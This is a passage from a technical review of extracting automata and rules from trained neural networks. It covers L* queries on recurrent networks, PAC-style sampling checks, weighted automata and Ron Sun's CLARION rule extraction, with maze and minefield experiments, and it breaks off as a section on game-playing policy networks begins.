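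The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives an automaton with two states. The starting state accepts, and both symbols lead from it to a rejecting state. From the rejecting state, a leads back to the same state and b leads to the starting state. This automaton wrongly accepts bb, so suppose bb is the counterexample.

L* adds b and bb to the upper part. The rows for a and b are equal, since both contain a single 0, but ab belongs to the language and bb does not. The table is inconsistent, and a new column for the ending b removes the inconsistency:

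| Beginning | Part of table | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | 1 | 0 |
| a | upper | 0 | 1 |
| b | upper | 0 | 0 |
| bb | upper | 0 | 0 |
| aa | lower | 0 | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 | 0 |
| ba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| bba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| bbb | lower | 0 | 0 |

The upper part has three distinct rows, which give the three states of the correct automaton. One is the start state, one means that an a has been read but its b has not, and one means that the string can no longer be correct. The next equivalence query returns "yes", so L* stops, having needed the labels of only 14 different strings.

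For a regular language, L* always finishes in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample. Every automaton it proposes is the smallest that agrees with the answers so far.

### Comparing an automaton with a network

Running the network on a string answers any membership query about that string, but it cannot answer an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings to compare and infinitely many possible hidden states. Exact equivalence is undecidable for recurrent networks in general.

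In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use the network's hidden states to answer equivalence queries approximately, so their method works only partly from outside. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and extract a second machine from these by breadth-first search, as Omlin and Giles did. If the automaton from L* and the machine from the regions disagree about a string, running the network on that string shows which one misclassifies it.

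The method follows the same strings through the proposed automaton and the regions at once, and pairs each region with the state that the automaton has reached. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

- The network accepts a string that the automaton rejects, or the reverse. That string is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
- One region is paired with two different states of the automaton. Since the automaton is minimal, some ending leads to acceptance from one of these states and to rejection from the other. The method adds that ending to the strings that led to the region and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the automaton on any of them, this is a counterexample. If it agrees on all of them, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits the region and starts the comparison again.

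To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Each split adds only one region, regardless of the number of hidden units. The method starts with only one region, and a division this coarse can lead it to accept a tiny, wrong automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer, along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most. They also supply one string that belongs to the language and one that does not.

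Every counterexample is a string that the network and the extracted automaton classify differently, and L* adds states only when the network's outputs require them. The extracted automaton therefore never has more states than the smallest automaton that recognises the network's language. A badly placed grid, by contrast, can create states that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour.

The comparison can still miss an error, as happens with the one-unit network. After five membership queries, L* proposes the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of b's. The method starts with one region, which contains both the network's starting value, 0.9, and its value after one b, 0.16. The automaton is in different states at these two points, and the network accepts one string and rejects the other, so the method splits the region, for example halfway between the values,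 at 0.53. A second b gives 0.826, which is in the same region as 0.9 and corresponds to the same automaton state. No conflict remains, so the method accepts the automaton without trying a third b. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two machines does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues applied the method to LSTMs and to gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have a simpler gated design. All the networks classified their training strings perfectly. For each of the seven Tomita languages, they trained a GRU network with two layers of 100 units and extracted the correct automaton from it in less than two seconds.

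They also generated random automata with five or ten states, trained networks with 50 to 500 units per layer on them, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 of 54 experiments, the method finished and returned an automaton with exactly the same language as the original. Many of the other extracted automata closely matched their networks. For the GRUs trained on ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9 per cent of strings 1,000 symbols long, and all but one had about 9 to 11 states. But in one experiment with an LSTM, the method stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

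The grid method did much worse on the GRUs trained on ten-state automata. Even with only two intervals per unit, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Its unfinished machines often had more than 60,000 states and could process hardly any strings of 1,000 symbols to the end.

No finite automaton can correctly recognize strings of letters with balanced parentheses, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each. More than half were balanced, with nesting up to depth 11, and the rest were balanced strings that had been made incorrect by small changes. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata for both networks were correct up to depth 8. Near the end of the extraction from the GRU, the method also found an unbalanced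 string that the network accepted. When counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM.

Yellin and Weiss later used such series of automata to extract context-free grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting that finite automata cannot. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021), they look for a repeating pattern in how each automaton grows out of the one before. For parentheses, each new automaton contains another copy of the part that handles one opening and one closing parenthesis. A few rules for attaching such parts describe the whole infinite series, and they construct the grammar from these rules. Their algorithm tolerates some errors in the series, because automata extracted from real networks seldom fit the pattern exactly.

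The networks in the next table made no errors on test sets of 2,000 strings, but the method found strings that each of them wrongly accepted:

| Task | Network | Wrongly accepted string | Last automaton within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 25.net | 134 states |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere between them | LSTM | aca11 | 118 states |
| Lists in square brackets, with commas between the items | GRU | [S, | 441 states |

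The method found an error in the email network, 25.net, in 1.6 seconds, while 400 seconds of random sampling found none. For the digits, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. A test that measured only accuracy on the task would have ended there, but the comparison with the network continued for another 85 seconds, until it found that the network accepts aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

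The last automaton was large in all three cases, but it described the network accurately in only two. The correct automaton for the digits needs only seven states, but the extracted one had 118 and agreed with the network on more than 99.9 per cent of the sampled strings of every length. The list automaton had 441 states and agreed with its network on all the sampled strings. These two automata are large because their networks had learned something more complicated than the task. The email automaton had 134 states but agreed with its network hardly better than chance on the training strings, so it is not a usable description. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what that network had learned.

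L* cannot treat a few odd answers as noise. Each answer that does not fit the simple rule can add states to the automaton, so if a network makes many small errors, the automaton keeps growing until time runs out. Weiss and colleagues call such networks "annoyingly frequent".

### Random sampling with a guarantee

Angluin suggested another way to replace equivalence queries, for cases where the answers come from a human expert who cannot judge a whole description at once. The algorithm draws random strings and compares the expert's answers with those of the proposed description. If they all agree, it treats the result as a "yes", and any disagreement is a counterexample. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applies this idea to networks. The method doesn't use hidden states, so it works for a network of any design.

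The guarantee is of a type that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and that later researchers named "probably approximately correct". It has two parameters. The tolerance ε is the share of strings on which the automaton may disagree with the network, and δ is the risk that the method returns an automaton that exceeds this tolerance. For the *i*-th equivalence query, the number of strings to draw is

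*r*ᵢ = (1/ε)(*i* ln 2 − ln δ), rounded up.

If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings, the chance that a single random string misses the disagreement is below 1 − ε. The chance that all *r* strings miss it is below (1 − ε) to the power *r*, which is at most e to the power −ε*r*. The formula for *r*ᵢ keeps this chance to at most δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on, so the total is at most δ.

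With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 100 × (0.693 + 2.996), or 369 strings, and the tenth needs 993. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of symbols.

The guarantee applies only to strings drawn in the same way as the sample. If the sample contains only strings of up to 20 symbols, the guarantee does not cover longer ones, and the two-state automaton for the one-unit network passes every time. If instead each string has 50 symbols, with a and b equally likely at each position, the automaton and the network disagree on about 0.23 per cent of strings, which are those with an odd number of b's, 35 or more. A sample of 369 strings has about a 42 per cent chance of missing all of these. The guarantee still holds when it does, because 0.23 per cent is below the tolerance of 1 per cent.

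Rare strings may also be the ones that matter. Random strings seldom contain deeply nested parentheses that all close correctly, so an automaton that handles only shallow nesting can agree with the network on nearly all of them. A smaller ε helps, but the number of strings needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a tolerance of one in a million, the first query needs about 3.7 million strings.

L* may also never finish, because the network's language may not be regular. Mayr and Yovine therefore stop it when the automaton has too many states or the queries become too long, and then calculate what the last test still shows. If *k* of *r* strings revealed a disagreement, the tolerance they can guarantee is

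ε* = (ln C(*r*, *k*) − ln δ) / (*r* − *k*),

where C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* strings from *r*. For 100 strings and δ = 0.05, it is 3.0 per cent with no disagreements and 7.7 per cent with one.

Mayr tried this on an LSTM that had learned its task badly and gave the wrong answer for 43 per cent of test strings. All 20 runs reached the limit on the number of states. Because the sampling was random, they returned six different automata, with 11 to 13 states. Each disagreed with the network on less than 5 per cent of test strings, so the automata described the network fairly faithfully.

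### Checking one requirement at a time

Checking whether a network meets a particular requirement does not take a description of all its behaviour. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L* to learn only the strings that the network accepts and that violate the requirement. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the string and separately check whether the string violates the requirement. Any string that meets both conditions is a definite violation. If L* finds none and returns an automaton that accepts nothing, violations are probably rare among strings like those in the sample.

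Checking the network directly avoids false alarms from errors in an extracted automaton. One network had learned sequences of events from a car's cruise control, with the requirement that braking never comes before acceleration. Extraction from the whole network succeeded seven times, and five of the resulting automata violated the requirement. But a search of two million random sequences found none that violated the requirement and were accepted by both the network and one of these automata. The direct check found no violation in any run.

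Another network classified logs from a system that stores files across many computers. It labelled 98.35 per cent of 33,600 test logs correctly and labelled no abnormal log as normal. Twelve of the 29 symbols in the data occurred only in abnormal logs, so Mayr and colleagues checked whether the network ever accepted a sequence containing one of them. All ten runs found such sequences, on average within a few seconds. This had not shown up in testing because the test logs came from the same source as the training data, whereas L* can try any combination of symbols.

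### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

Many networks return a number for each string, such as a probability, instead of accepting or rejecting it. A weighted automaton can describe such a network. It keeps a list of numbers, one for each state, and each symbol has a matrix of weights that changes the list. For a string *x*₁…*x*ₙ, it computes

*f*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ) = **α** *A*(*x*₁) … *A*(*x*ₙ) **β**,

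where **α** is the list at the start, *A*(*x*) is the matrix for symbol *x*, and **β** turns the final list into one number.

To find these weights from outside, a researcher can put the network's outputs in a Hankel matrix. Like the table in L*, it has a row for each beginning and a column for each ending, but its entries can be any numbers. Suppose that a network returns the number of b's in a string. Part of its Hankel matrix is:

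| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by b | Followed by bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| bb | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The row for bb is twice the row for b minus the row for the empty string. All further rows are also combinations of the rows for b and the empty string, so the matrix has rank 2. The rank of the full, infinite matrix is the smallest number of states that a weighted automaton for the function can have.

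The two basic rows are the states, and the combinations give the weights. The list starts at (1, 0), which represents the row of the empty string. Reading a changes nothing, and reading b turns (*u*, *v*) into (−*v*, *u* + 2*v*). The output is the second number. After one, two and three b's, the list is (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 3), so the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. Two states are enough to count any number of b's, which no finite automaton can do.

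L* counts distinct rows, while this method counts rows that are not combinations of others. In the table for repetitions of ab, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) give L* three states. The rank is 2, because a weighted automaton can represent "the string can no longer be right" by setting every number in its list to zero.

A real network's outputs do not follow such a pattern exactly. If the network returned 4.1 instead of 4 for bbbb, the three rows above would no longer be combinations of each other, and the rank would be 3. Spectral methods handle this with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices in order of size. For the exact matrix, the sizes are 6.87, 0.87 and 0. The error changes the last size to about 0.02, and discarding the simple matrix of that size leaves two states again. The researcher decides how many of these simple matrices to keep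 and, because the full matrix is infinite, which beginnings and endings to include.

Weiss (2021), in slides for a conference on learning grammars, credits Ayache and colleagues with applying spectral learning to recurrent networks in 2018. Their method needs only the network's outputs. Okudono and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, extend the approach of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav to numerical outputs. They start from Balle and Mohri's version of L* for weighted automata. For equivalence queries, they use regression on the network's hidden states to decide which strings are most likely to be counterexamples, and try those first.

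The weights are harder to read than the arrows of a finite automaton. In the counting example, one weight is negative, so it cannot be a probability. The automaton is also never in just one state, so a rule such as "in this state, given b, go to that state" does not describe it. In 2019 Weiss and colleagues therefore adapted L* to deterministic weighted automata, which are always in one state and give a probability for each possible next symbol. The adapted algorithm treats two beginnings as the same state if the network's probabilities after them differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

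In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) show how to extract an ordinary automaton when the training data contains only strings that belong to the language, which reduces the amount of labelled data required. They train a network to predict the next symbol and use its predictions to decide whether to accept or reject a string. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies L* to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

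## How does Ron Sun's method turn steps of experience into rules?

The methods for recurrent networks usually start from a finished network and return an automaton. Ron Sun's method runs while the network is still learning, and its rules say what an agent should do. When an action turns out well, the program records the situation and the action as a rule, and later experience widens, narrows or deletes it. (Ron Sun is not the same person as G. Z. Sun or Meng Sun, who both worked on extracting automata from networks.)

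The method belongs to a psychological theory of how people learn skills. Most models at the time were top-down, meaning that a learner first acquires explicit knowledge of a task and then turns it into skill through practice. In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) argue that people also learn in the opposite direction, from skill to explicit knowledge. They point to experiments in which people learned to control a simulated system but could not state the rules they were using. In a 1989 experiment by Stanley and colleagues, people's explicit knowledge of such a task lagged behind their ability to do it.

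Sun's model of this process is CLARION (Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line). Its lower level is a neural network that contains the skill, and its upper level is a set of explicit rules learned from the network's successes. The program repeats the same steps for as long as the agent acts:

1. Observe the current situation *x*.
2. Compute the network's value for each possible action.
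3. Find the rules whose conditions *x* meets, and the actions they specify.
4. Combine the results of steps 2 and 3, and choose an action *a*.
5. Take the action, and observe the new situation *y* and any reward *r*.
6. Adjust the network by Q-learning.
7. Build or revise rules with the Rule-Extraction-Refinement algorithm.

In this method, a transition is the record (*x*, *a*, *y*, *r*). It contains what the agent sensed and did, but nothing about the network's hidden units.

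### Learning the value of actions

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way of learning from rewards that may arrive many steps after the actions that led to them. For each situation *x* and action *a*, the network learns a number *Q*(*x*, *a*) that estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes *a* in *x* and always chooses the best action afterward.

Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *i* steps later is multiplied by γ to the power *i*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, the action that reaches the goal has a value of 1, the best action one step earlier has a value of 0.9, and the best action two steps earlier has a value of 0.81. The values rise along the path to the goal, so an agent with accurate values can reach it by taking the highest-valued action at each step.

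After each step, the program calculates the difference

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*y*, *b*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*),

where max *Q*(*y*, *b*) is the value of the best action *b* in the new situation. The first two terms are a new estimate of what the action was worth, made with knowledge of its result, and the last term is the old estimate. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The network has one output unit for each action, and only the unit for the action taken receives an error signal.

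In *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996) tested an early version of CLARION in a maze. The agent could sense only whether there was a wall, an opening or the goal directly to its left, ahead and to its right. It could move forward, turn left or turn right. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for hitting a wall.

The agent does not always take the action with the highest value, because it also has to try alternatives. The probability of each action is

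*p*(*a* | *x*) = e^(*Q*(*x*, *a*)/α) / Σ_b e^(*Q*(*x*, *b*)/α),

where the sum runs over all actions and the "temperature" α sets the amount of randomness. Suppose that the agent is at a point in a maze with openings to the left and ahead and a wall on the right, and that the network's values are 0.6 for moving forward, 0.5 for turning left and 0 for turning right. With α = 0.1, the setting in the maze experiments, the agent moves forward with a probability of 73 per cent, turns left with a probability of 27 per cent, and almost never turns right.

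### Building a rule from one step

Suppose the agent happens to turn left. It receives no reward, but the best action in its new situation has a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the difference is

0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22.

The program builds a rule if the difference exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the step. With a threshold of 0.1, it adds the rule "if there is an opening on the left, an opening ahead and a wall on the right, turn left". At first, the condition contains exactly the values that the agent sensed in *x*.

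The same difference also trains the network, but much more slowly. If each update moves the value of turning left a tenth of the way towards the new estimate of 0.72, the first update raises it from 0.5 to 0.522, which is still below the 0.6 for moving forward. The agent would need six such steps before turning left had the higher value, whereas the upper level contains the rule after one step.

The criterion selects actions that turn out better than the network predicted, which are not always the best actions. Once the values are accurate, the difference in a predictable environment is close to zero for every action, including the best one, and the program builds few new rules. The 1996 version of CLARION therefore used three criteria in turn. For the first 3 episodes (attempts at the task), it built a rule if the action immediately earned a sufficient reward. For the next 20, it used this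 difference, which also takes later rewards into account. For the last 37, it built a rule if the action's value was close to the highest value in that situation. The 1998 version uses only the second criterion.

### Widening, narrowing and deleting rules

A rule built from a single step may be too narrow, or the step may have been lucky. The program therefore keeps two counts for the condition *C* of each rule:

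- PM(*C*), the positive matches, is the number of times that the situation met *C*, the agent took the rule's action, and the result was good.
- NM(*C*), the negative matches, is the same number for results that were not good.

The program keeps the same counts for every condition that differs from *C* by one value, such as "wall or opening on the right" instead of "wall on the right". *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, describes a later version of CLARION that also multiplies all counts by 0.9 at the end of each episode, which gives recent experience more weight.

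A result counts as good if max *Q*(*y*, *b*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *r* exceeds a threshold. This formula omits the discount factor γ, which makes a difference late in training. When the values are accurate and the environment is predictable, the formula equals (1 − γ) · max *Q*(*y*, *b*), so with a low enough threshold, any step into a valuable situation counts as good, even if another action would have been better.

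To compare two conditions *A* and *B* for the same action, the program uses a measure that Sun and colleagues call information gain:

IG(*A*, *B*) = log₂[(PM(*A*) + 1) / (PM(*A*) + NM(*A*) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(*B*) + 1) / (PM(*B*) + NM(*B*) + 2)].

Each fraction is roughly the share of matches that were positive. The added 1 and 2 keep a condition from looking perfect after very little experience. For example, one positive match and no negative ones give a share of 2/3 instead of 1. The measure is 0 if the two shares are equal, and 1 if the share for *A* is twice the share for *B*.

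The program compares each rule with a "match-all" rule, which specifies the same action in every situation. After some more experience in the maze, the counts for turning left might be:

| Condition for turning left | Positive | Negative | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*: opening on the left, opening ahead, wall on the right | 8 | 1 | 9/11 = 0.818 |
| Match-all: any situation | 30 | 50 | 31/82 = 0.378 |
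| *C*′: as *C*, but wall or opening on the right | 12 | 1 | 13/15 = 0.867 |

This gives IG(*C*, match-all) = log₂(0.818/0.378) = 1.11, which means that turning left succeeds more than twice as often under the rule's condition as in general. For the wider condition, IG(*C*′, *C*) = log₂(0.867/0.818) = 0.08. Its share of successes is slightly higher because turning left also succeeded all four times when there was an opening on the right.

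The program can then change the rule in three ways:

- **Expansion.** If IG(*C*, match-all) is above a first threshold, and adding one value to the condition would improve it, the program adds the value that gives the greatest improvement.
- **Shrinking.** If IG(*C*, match-all) is below a second threshold, and removing one value would improve the condition, the program removes the value whose removal helps most.
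- **Deletion.** If shrinking leaves a condition that no situation can meet, the program deletes the rule.

If the first threshold is 1, the rule in the example expands to "if there is an opening on the left, an opening ahead, and a wall or an opening on the right, turn left". The program then resets the rule's counts to zero and deactivates any narrower rules that the expanded rule covers. It keeps those narrower rules on a list so that it can restore them if the expanded rule fails.

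Suppose the expanded rule fails. It has 3 positive and 9 negative matches, while the match-all rule has reached 40 and 60. The adjusted shares are 4/14 and 41/102, so the measure is −0.49. All 3 positive matches but only 2 of the negative ones occurred with a wall on the right. Removing "opening" from the right-hand side would double the share from 4/14 to 4/7, a gain of exactly 1. If the second threshold is 0, the program removes "opening", which returns the rule to its original condition.

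Wilson and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which people respond to a mark that appears in one of four positions, in a repeating sequence. After the mark appears in positions 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, the first rule might be "if the last five positions were 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, the next is 4". Expansion can add accepted values for the first of those five until it no longer matters, and then do the same for the third. The rule then depends only on the second, fourth and fifth.

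### Combining rules and network

The rules affect the agent's behaviour as soon as they exist. One way to combine the two levels is to compute a weighted sum for each action, *w*₁ · *v* + *w*₂ · *q*, where *v* is 1 if a rule specifies the action and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the network's value for the action. The program then chooses an action at random with the formula above, using these sums instead of the network's values.

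In a later study, *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, Slusarz and Sun (2001) set the weights to 0.2 for the rules and 0.8 for the network. With these weights, the sums in the maze example after the first left turn are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.522 = 0.618 for turning left and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for moving forward. The probability of turning left rises to 80 per cent, compared with 31 per cent using only the updated network. A single success can therefore change the agent's behaviour much faster through the rules than through the network.

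The 1996 experiments also used a simpler method, in which the agent follows the rules in a fixed percentage of steps, if at least one rule applies, and otherwise uses the network. The 1998 version sets the weights automatically. Wilson and colleagues describe a related scheme that chooses between the levels with probabilities based on each level's past success rate. In another of their schemes, a rule can also block an action.

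Whichever method is used, the rules affect the network's training because they change which steps the agent takes, and the network learns from those steps.

### Faster learning and transfer to new mazes

To test whether the rules help, Sun and colleagues compared CLARION with Q-learning alone in the maze. They first tuned the network's settings by trial and error, then ran each version 50 times for 60 episodes. Q-learning alone took an average of 15,348 moves to complete them. The versions with rules took between about 4,600 and 6,500, and ended with an average of six to nine rules.

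Sun and colleagues then ran the trained agents in the same maze and in a larger one that was new to the agents. They also ran each agent with only its network or only its rules. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal for Q-learning and for four of the eight versions of CLARION. "Refined" means that the program also expanded, shrank, merged and deleted rules.

| Version | First maze: both levels | Network only | Rules only | Larger maze: both levels | Network only | Rules only |
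|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | – | 149 | – | – | 1,681 | – |
| Rules in 80% of steps | 11 | 36 | 13 | 492 | 1,290 | 234 |
| Rules in 80% of steps, refined | 22 | 55 | 107 | 416 | 1,582 | 722 |
| Rules with 20% weight | 21 | 82 | 31 | 498 | 1,587 | 392 |
| Rules with 20% weight, refined | 36 | 67 | 65 | 761 | 2,028 | 957 |

In the first maze, the two levels together always did better than either alone. Even without the rules, the networks that had trained alongside them did better than the network trained only by Q-learning, so the rules had helped the networks learn.

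In the larger maze, the rules alone performed better than the network alone in all eight versions. The networks trained with rules had no consistent advantage over ordinary Q-learning in that maze, so the better transfer came from the rules. A rule such as "if there is an opening on the left, turn left" can apply in any maze with similar corners.

Refinement made the rules worse on their own. In both mazes and for every way of combining the levels, the agent took more steps with refined rules than with unrefined ones. Sun and colleagues also found that refinement did not speed up learning. This version widened a rule after a single successful use, whereas the 1998 version requires evidence from the match counts. The maze results therefore support building rules from successful steps, but they do not show that the later refinement procedure works.

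CLARION had a similar advantage over Q-learning on a harder task. The agent had to steer an underwater vessel to a target within 200 steps, through a field of 10 mines that were randomly placed each time. In 500 training episodes, Q-learning alone succeeded an average of 38 times, while the versions of CLARION averaged between 254 and 302 successes.

### The minefield experiments with people

The 1998 paper uses the same task, with more mines, to compare CLARION with human learners. People sat in front of a screen with gauges for the fuel left, the direction and distance of the target, and the closeness of mines in seven directions. The time limit was tight, so they had little opportunity to plan. Sun and colleagues varied the training to make people rely more or less on explicit thought, and changed the model to match:

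| Condition | What people did | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 episodes a day for five days, with 60 mines | None |
| Verbalisation | The same, but on some days they also watched replays of a few episodes and described their thinking | Lower thresholds for learning rules, and replay of stored episodes |
| Over-verbalisation | Described their thinking for 15 of 25 episodes | Even lower thresholds |
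| Dual task | Listened to a series of words while steering, and responded to words from one category | Much higher thresholds |
| Transfer | Practised with 30 mines, with or without the second task, then steered through 60 mines without it | Higher thresholds during practice with the second task |

Each experiment compared 10 people with 10 runs of the model. The second task made both people and the model perform worse, during training and after the move to 60 mines. Moderate verbalisation improved the performance of both. The size of these effects did not differ significantly between people and the model.

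Too much verbalisation lowered performance. People who described their thinking for more than half of the episodes succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those who verbalised moderately. Excluding one person who reached 60 per cent, the over-verbalising group's rate was about 3 per cent. According to Sun and colleagues, the model showed the same decline when they lowered the thresholds further.

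They also compared the learning curves, which show how the success rate changes with practice, for the standard, verbalisation and dual-task conditions. The correlations between the human and model curves ranged from .82 to .91. An earlier one-page report, *A Summary of Skill Learning Using A Bottom-Up Model* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1997), adds that what people said while verbalising supported the idea of bottom-up learning.

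These correlations are weaker evidence for the two-level theory than they may appear, because any two success rates that rise steadily with practice will correlate strongly, even if different processes produce them. The researchers also chose which thresholds to raise or lower based on how they expected each condition to affect people's explicit thinking. The experiments show that a two-level model can reproduce the human results, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly verify each level's contribution.

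Slusarz and Sun applied CLARION to another set of human experiments, in which people tried to keep a simulated sugar factory at a target output by changing the size of its workforce. The output depended on the workforce and the previous output, with random noise added. In this study, the program started with simple numerical formulas as its rules, rather than taking rules from the network. It deleted formulas that failed too often and moved on to more complex ones when none were left. People who had to explain their thinking hit the target an average of 2.57 times in every ten trials, compared with 1.97 for those who did not. The model's averages were 2.95 and 2.28.

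*From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures*, a later set of slides by Sun, compares the two sources of rules on the same human data. The model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between its scores and people's) was 0.113 with both kinds of rule, below 0.4 with only the formulas, and above 1 with only rules extracted from the network. For this task, extraction alone therefore explained human performance less well than testing rules that did not come from the network.

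### Extracting plans

A rule gives one action for one kind of situation. Sun also developed methods for extracting whole plans, which specify a sequence of actions in advance. An agent trained by Q-learning has only values, not a plan, and chooses each action after observing the result of the last one.

*Learning Plans without a priori Knowledge* (Sun and Sessions, 2000) describes a two-stage method. First, the agent learns the values of actions without prior knowledge of the domain. The program then uses these values to search for a plan. It predicts the situations each action would lead to and their probabilities, then continues the search from those situations without carrying out any actions.

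The number of possible plans grows too quickly for a complete search. With three actions, there are 59,049 plans of ten steps. Sun and Sessions use beam search, which keeps only a few partial plans at each step. They identify the most promising ones from the learned values.

A small example shows the general idea. Suppose that turning left leads to situation A with a probability of 90 per cent and to situation B with a probability of 10 per cent. Moving forward always leads to B, and turning right leads to a dead end. The best actions in A, in B and in the dead end have values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The three first steps then score:

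- left: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77;
- forward: 0.5;
- right: 0.1.

A search that keeps two partial plans discards the right turn. It extends each of the other two by all three actions, scores the six results, and again keeps the best two. Over ten steps, it scores 57 partial plans.

A plan is easier to explain than a table of values, and people or programs can reason about it before anyone acts. But Sun describes the extracted plans as "open-loop", which means the agent carries them out without checking the result of each action. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 90 per cent chance of going as predicted, the whole plan has only a 35 per cent chance. An agent that checks its situation after each step can correct such deviations.

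*Learning Plans without a priori Knowledge* also includes results on the soundness and completeness of the search. In planning, a search is normally called sound if the plans it returns will work, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither term means that the plans describe the network correctly. An extracted plan depends on the predictions as well as on the network's values, so a wrong prediction may lead to a bad plan even if the values are accurate.

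### Do the rules describe the network?

The left turn in the maze shows how a rule can differ from the network it came from. The network assigned a value of 0.6 to moving forward and 0.5 to turning left, and the agent turned left only because its choices are partly random. The rule "turn left" was still correct by the program's criterion, which uses the result and the value of the action taken but not the values of the alternatives. The rule was a wrong description of the network when the program built it, though it may have guided the agent better than the network did.

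The rules and the network can also differ for several other reasons. If the network repeatedly chooses an action that gives bad results, that choice does not become a rule, so the rules leave out many of the network's errors. After building a rule, the program revises the rule's condition according to the results of actions and never checks whether the network gives the rule's action the highest value. The network also changes slightly after every step, while a rule stays the same until its counts justify a revision.

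The two levels are still connected because the network's values help decide which results count as good, so errors in those values can also produce bad rules. The third criterion in the 1996 version came closest to describing the network, because it selected actions whose values were at or near the highest in the situation. But refinement could later change even a rule that met this criterion.

The rules' conditions contain only what the agent senses. In the 1998 paper, the lower level can be a recurrent network, whose choice of action may also depend on its hidden state. Such a network could choose different actions in two situations with the same current gauge readings, and no rule based only on those readings could describe both choices. An automaton extracted from the hidden states could distinguish the two situations.

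The 1998 paper and the later studies of the sugar factory compare the whole model with people. They do not measure fidelity, which would show how far the two levels differ. The 1996 maze results come closer to measuring it because they give each level's performance separately. In the larger maze, one version needed 234 steps with its rules and 1,290 with its network, so the two levels probably chose different actions in many situations, although random choices may explain some of the gap. Similar scores would not have proved that the levels agreed, because two different routes through a maze can be equally long.

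Sun had other reasons for extracting rules. In 1996 he and his colleagues listed three benefits of explicit knowledge: it guides an agent in new situations, speeds up learning, and can be communicated to other agents. The maze experiments provide evidence for the first two. *Knowledge extraction from reinforcement learning* also lists better learning and more usable results as advantages of extracting rules and plans. For these purposes, a rule that corrects the network is useful. In his later slides, Sun describes bottom-up learning as "a kind of rational reconstruction of implicit knowledge", and a reconstruction need not copy every error of the original.

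Agreement with the network matters more when the rules are supposed to explain it. *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture* (Killian and Sun, 2025) puts Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, in the lower level. A modified version of Rule-Extraction-Refinement produces rules about short sequences of words for the upper level, and the system uses these rules to predict people's personality from their essays. Killian and Sun hope for both better performance and greater explainability. A rule that corrects the language model would improve performance, but would give a wrong account of how the model reached its prediction.

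## What have extracted rules shown about networks that act in or predict an environment?

CLARION builds its rules while the network is still learning. Most later work on agents extracts rules from a policy (an agent's way of choosing actions) after training, so researchers can compare the rules with a network that no longer changes. Extraction from a recurrent policy usually produces a finite-state machine, while a list of if-then rules is enough for a policy without memory.

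### Finite machines from game-playing networks

A network that plays a video game receives images, not symbols from a small alphabet. Both its hidden states and its inputs must therefore become discrete before anyone can write a transition table. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do this by adding parts to the network itself:

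1. Train a recurrent network to play the game.
2. Run it many times, with some random actions for variety. Record its hidden states and the features that it computes from each image.
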